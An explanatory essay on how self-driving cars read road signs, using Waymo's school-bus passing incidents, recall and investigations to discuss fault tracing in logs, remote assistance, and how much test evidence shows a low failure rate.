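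Finally, the car needs a safe default in case no answer comes, and it should never treat the lack of an answer as permission to proceed. At the closed ramp, it should stay on the main road and take a later exit. In front of a closed street, it should wait or turn away.

Whether these agents count as drivers is disputed. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that if they do, companies have to answer questions about the agents' licences, jurisdiction and accountability. Senator Markey's office (2026) wants the strictest standards for cars with no human backup on board.

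### Should a car depend on maps and infrastructure?

Supporters of maps and connected roads argue that a camera can't read a sign that is hidden or missing, however good its software is. They can also point out that better maintenance and clearer signs help human drivers. Autocar reports that Thatcham found frequent errors in three cars' speed-limit displays and recommends improving the cameras, the map data and the way cars combine them.

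The argument for having cars read the road without external data is that such data will always be incomplete somewhere. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (*Online Mapping*, 2025) describes detailed maps as costly to make and harder to maintain, because nobody can yet reliably detect every local change. Kia says its speed-limit system may be wrong in places such as new roads and roads under construction.

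Agencies also struggle to keep physical signs correct. In *Evaluation of Errors in Road Signs in a Long Roadwork Zone*, Pashkevich and Bartusiak (2025) judged 36% of the signs along a 69.6 km Polish work zone unnecessary. They also found 12 cases where signs gave drivers false information. Many of the unnecessary signs were repeated speed limits, which may help a camera that missed the first one. But an agency that leaves old signs standing may also leave old entries in a digital feed.

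The two positions differ less than they seem to, since a car can use a map without relying on it. A team can test what happens when the map or feed is missing or wrong by driving the car through the same roadworks with correct data, with no data and with last month's map. If the car stays out of the closed lane only with correct data, it depends on that data, and its operational design domain should include only roads where someone keeps the data up to date.

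## Finding the cause of a missed sign and judging the evidence of safety

When a self-driving car fails to stop at a stop sign, the cause may be the camera's view, the software or advice from remote staff, and each needs a different fix. Engineers find the cause by checking how the system handled the sign at each step, from the raw image to the brakes.

### Following one sign through the logs

A car's computers can record what each program received and produced. With these logs, an engineer can ask six questions in order.

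| Question | Evidence that answers it | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Was the sign visible? | Raw camera images, shown to people | No software could have read it from those images |
| Did the detector find it? | The boxes drawn in each frame | The car didn't see the sign |
| Did the classifier name it correctly? | The scores in each frame and the name the tracker settled on | The car misclassified it |
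| Did the software apply it correctly? | The stored rule, with its lane, hours and extent | The car misunderstood what it required |
| Did the rule reach the planner? | Time-stamped messages, including map data and remote advice | A correct reading arrived late, got lost or gave way to another source |
| Did the car obey? | The planner's options and their costs, and the brake commands | The car acted wrongly |

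The first "no" doesn't always fully explain the failure. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h runs a stop sign, and the logs show that the detector found the sign only 25 m away, just too late to stop even with firm braking. The engineer can replay the drive with a correct detection inserted at 60 m. If the car now stops, the late detection was enough to cause the failure. If it still drives through, perhaps because the software assigned the sign to a side road, there are two faults, and a better detector alone wouldn't have prevented the failure.

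A replay has to use the software version that was in the car that day. It is reliable only until the replayed car moves differently from the real one. After that, the recorded images show the road from the wrong position, and the engineer needs a simulator to generate new ones.

A missed sign is hardest to trace when no images of it were saved. If a car never detects the sign, nothing prompts it to flag the moment in its log, and it may soon delete the images. A fleet can reduce this problem by saving the raw images whenever a car detects no sign where a map or another car has recorded one.

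Video from outside the car is a poor substitute for the car's own images. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* describes a driverless Waymo that drove through tape at a crash scene on 20 November 2026. Waymo says the tape had come loose and fallen to the ground before the car inched forward. The car's images would show where the tape was when the car moved.

### A stop sign on the side of a bus

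When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and an octagonal stop sign, called a stop arm, swings out from its left side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

This rule differs from the one for a stop sign on a post, where a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. A car that treated the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign would stop briefly and drive on. The stop arm's sign is also small. If it is 45 cm wide, the camera in the earlier example records it as 18 pixels wide from 50 m, about the distance at which a car doing 35 mph has to start braking gently.

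On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation that October. The bus probably hid the stop arm at first, so the lights or the bus itself must have made the car stop.

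NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then moved off while the signals were still on. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new method, the software classified the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved to get out of the way.

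If Waymo is right, neither part caused the fault alone, and replaying one of these encounters with each combination of old and new software should give the following results.

| Prediction method | Rule for priority vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | Before the fix | Stays stopped |
| August release | Before the fix | Moves off |
| Before August | After the fix | Stays stopped |
| August release | After the fix | Stays stopped |

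The fix stopped the car from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo doesn't say whether it also corrected the mistaken prediction. If it didn't, the same mistake could still affect how the car behaves around other vehicles.

### What the recall leaves unexplained

The dates of the school bus violations don't fit a single cause. Waymo says its cars began passing stopped school buses only with the August release, which most cars received in mid-September. But Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin ISD's bus cameras had recorded violations since the first week of the school year. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), puts the total at 19 by 20 November. In the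 recall, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

The videos don't all fit either. Some show cars that didn't stop for the bus at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video in which the car stopped only after it had committed the violation. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, makes the same objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He adds that a bus with its door open isn't about to move, so a car in front of it has no reason to clear the way.

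Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was also examining how well its cars recognise the signals, but it doesn't show that recognition had failed.

A wrong answer from remote assistance led to a different failure on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on the incident from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. In daylight and clear weather, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its lights flashing and two stop arms out. After three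 other vehicles had passed the bus, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past.

The question covered exactly the fact the car needed, but its good wording did not prevent the error. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent could see. The video may have been too small or too short to show the lights flashing. Waiting would have had little downside, yet the car stopped waiting because of a single answer. Its designers could require a second agent to agree, or make the car wait while its own camera still detects a stop arm.

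The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, since the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

The table applies the six questions to what is publicly known, with some combined.

| Question | Cars in the recall | 12 January | Cars that never slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible? | Apparently | Yes | Unknown |
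| Detected and named? | Apparently, since the car yielded | The bus apparently, the signals unclear | Unknown |
| Applied correctly? | At first | At first | Unknown |
| Reached the planner? | Yes, with a false conclusion about blocking | A wrong "No" displaced it | Unknown |
| Obeyed? | No | The car followed the advice instead | No |

Neither of the two failures Waymo has explained involved an unseen sign, so training the classifier on more stop arms probably wouldn't have prevented them. The last column could still contain missed signs. A camera on the bus records what the car did, but only Waymo has the logs of what the car's software detected.

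### Did the remedy work?

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, so these violations are weak evidence that it failed.

Later incidents are stronger evidence. Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and its vehicles passed stopped school buses again on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another passing on 25 March.

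On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the fix failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both the query and the NTSB's investigation were still open that month.

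Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it reduced their weekly rate. The 2025 school year had run for about 13 weeks when Waymo finished the update, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before the query. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 73% would have come after the fix. A share of 60% would mean the rate fell by almost half, and a share of 90% would mean it more than tripled. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed. Because incidents continued after the fix, it didn't remove every cause.

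Waymo's reply is better evidence than it may seem, at least for Austin. Cameras there recorded 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November 2026 would have produced about 30 citations. After the fix, there were at least five passings in about 14 school weeks, and even that slower rate would have produced about seven over the same 20 weeks. At the slower rate, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 1,000 if incidents were independent.

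This assumes that Waymo's cars met as many buses as before and that the district enforced the law in the same way. An illegal pass leads to a citation only if the camera's software flags it, a contractor's staff keep the clip, and the police agree (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). In cities where buses have no cameras, a lack of citations is very weak evidence of safety.

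### How many clean encounters are enough?

If a system fails in a share $p$ of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Each failure during the test raises the number required.

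| Failures during the test | Upper limit | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. Even a system that fails on average once in 20,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. For a system that fails once in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

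The number applies to each condition separately, because 30,000 clean encounters in daylight provide almost no evidence about sign reading in low sun. The requirement in the earlier example allowed one missed stop sign in 20,000 encounters. Showing that a car meets it takes 60,000 clean encounters, or 300,000 km of driving with a stop sign every 5 km. If 2% of encounters happen in low sun, a team driving at random would need 15 million km to collect 60,000 encounters in that condition.

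Passing the same sign again adds less evidence than passing a new one. If a test has $n$ encounters, $m$ at each sign, and results at the same sign have a correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent encounters is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Passing each of 300 signs 100 times gives 30,000 encounters. If results for the same sign have a correlation of 0.3, those encounters provide about as much evidence as 980 independent ones. A test with no failures then supports an upper limit of only about one failure in 330 encounters.

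Waymo says it handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that means 3,000 a week, the fleet could collect 30,000 encounters in ten school weeks, so a large company could test on this scale. But the figure may include buses that were driving along.

Austin's failure rate also has to be calculated from encounters in Austin. Dividing its 1.5 violations a week by the 3,000 weekly encounters nationwide gives one failure in 2,000, but Austin had only about 200 of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars. If those cars had a proportional share of the encounters, about 200 a week, the rate was closer to one in 130. At the same 200 a week, the 20 school weeks without a citation amount to about 4,000 encounters, which supports an upper limit of one failure in 1,300. That would be a large improvement,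 but it is far from showing a rate of one in 10,000.

Sign encounters recorded with an old version of the software also don't test the new one. The August release introduced a fault into cars that had already driven 100 million miles. A company that changes its software every few weeks may never collect 30,000 encounters with one version, so it has to show by other means that an update hasn't made the car worse.

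### What simulation and staged tests can replace

Simulation works well for checking updates because a computer can run thousands of recorded and invented scenes overnight before a release. It should catch errors like the August fault, in which a new prediction method disrupted a rule that had worked until then. But Waymo's cars first stopped or slowed and only later moved off, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the fault. The simulated bus has to keep its signals on for as long as a real one does.

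Engineers can also use a simulator to stage scenes that would be too dangerous on the road, such as a child running out from behind a bus. They can change one detail at a time, which helps them find out why a car missed a sign.

Simulation can't show how often a scene occurs on real roads. Running ten scenes 3,000 times each gives 30,000 results, but putting 30,000 into the formula would be a serious mistake because the results are evidence about only ten scenes. The simulated bus and drivers also behave as their programmers expect, which is a particular weakness when the fault is in predicting what others will do. Rendered signs also differ from photographed ones, as the experiments with synthetic training images showed.

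Waymo reports that it successfully validated its November fix before installing it, but the passings continued. The validation didn't expose all the causes, and the recall report doesn't describe how it was done.

A team can check a simulator by recreating real encounters with known outcomes. If the simulated car fails in only 10 of 20 encounters where the real car failed, the simulator misses half the known failures. It will probably miss a larger share of failures nobody has seen yet, because engineers can't adjust the simulator to reproduce them.

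Deliberately collecting hard cases on real roads or a test track avoids the problem of artificial images. If condition $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of encounters and the car fails in a share $p_k$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Suppose faded stop signs in low sun make up 0.5% of stop sign encounters. If a team stages 300 independent encounters with such signs and sees no failures, it can put the failure rate for them below 1%. They then add at most 0.005% to the overall failure rate, or one failure in 20,000 encounters. If the team sampled encounters at random, it would have to pass about 60,000 stop signs to meet 300 like these, which is 200 times as many as it staged.

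This reduction in testing depends on knowing how common the condition is. If faded signs in low sun made up 5% of encounters instead of 0.5%, they could add one failure in every 2,000 encounters, so the share for each condition has to be measured in ordinary driving. Testers still have to show that the car reads ordinary signs without a failure over tens of thousands of encounters, but a fleet collects those during normal service. Staged tests also can't cover a condition that nobody thought of.

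The weighted average can also hide a serious local risk. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable in the average because the condition is rare, but a pedestrian who crosses at a faded sign facing the evening sun is exposed to that condition every day. To protect that person, a team has to set a failure limit for each condition, which requires a much larger test.

### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

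Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles. The district issued more than 7,000 citations in about one semester, including 24 to Waymo. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer claimed in December 2025 that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

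Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations are 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates that human drivers have about one for every 100, which makes Waymo's rate roughly ten times as high.

His comparison counts vehicles, but a taxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles give 1,000 miles a week for each Waymo, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 a week. So 200 Waymos drive as far as about 870 private cars, and their 24 violations come to 2.8 for every 100 private cars' worth of driving. If the fleet had 3,067 cars, each would drive less and the figure would be about 4.2. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's violation rate is still three or four times that of private cars, down from ten times.

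The best comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus rather than per mile, since a taxi driving at midnight meets no school buses. The cameras on Austin's school buses could provide this data if someone counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that passed, separately for Waymo and everyone else. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of human violations before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

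Human drivers and a fleet also fail in different patterns. According to the Austin police, about 98% of drivers who received a citation that semester didn't receive another. We can infer little about other drivers from one person's lapse, but a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of missing an unusual signal, about one will miss it, but if 1,000 cars with the same software see it in the same conditions, either nearly all or none may miss it. A fleet can therefore have a good average for months and then fail many times in one week.

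Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could educate drivers, but a fast update helps only if it fixes the right fault.

### Does a low crash rate settle the matter?

Waymo's main argument is that its cars crash less often than human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The argument is strong because traffic laws are meant to prevent injuries, and the comparison covers every kind of situation the cars meet.

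Waymo also argues that a car passing a bus can still detect and avoid a child, and that none of the incidents caused a collision. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. By the formula for clean tests, 32 passings without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 9%, so the record so far offers little reassurance.

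A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January shows the strength and limits of that second layer of protection. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. A Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly so close to a school, which the comparison doesn't account for. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools. A stopped bus can hide a child just as an SUV can, which is why the law requires drivers to wait instead of relying on their brakes.

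Koopman argues that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, so a good average doesn't excuse a known fault. Britain's law uses the same benchmark. He adds that most of Waymo's miles were driven on earlier software, so they don't show that the current version is safe. Waymo's recall supports this point, since the company traces the fault to an update. But a crash rate that stays low through many updates is still evidence that updates seldom do great harm.

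Jonathan Handel, a technology lawyer, told Fox 10 Phoenix that Waymo's safety claims are incomplete and called for more research by third parties. Such research would help most with the school bus incidents, because outsiders don't have the logs or know how many school buses the cars have encountered.

A reader replied to Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare cases could still save many lives, and asked whether that trade is worth making. The trade may be worth making if those are the only options. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads for more than eight hours each school day, and Waymo refused. If Waymo's crash figures are right and human drivers made those trips instead, staying off the roads during those hours could cause more injuries than it prevented.

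But Koopman also suggests narrower measures. Waymo could keep its cars away from scheduled bus stops, put safety drivers in the cars near them, or have every car treat any stopped school bus as loading. The last measure would occasionally make passengers wait, but it would keep nearly all of the benefit Waymo claims. A low crash rate is therefore a good argument for running the fleet, but it doesn't justify letting the cars pass stopped school buses while the company looks for the cause.
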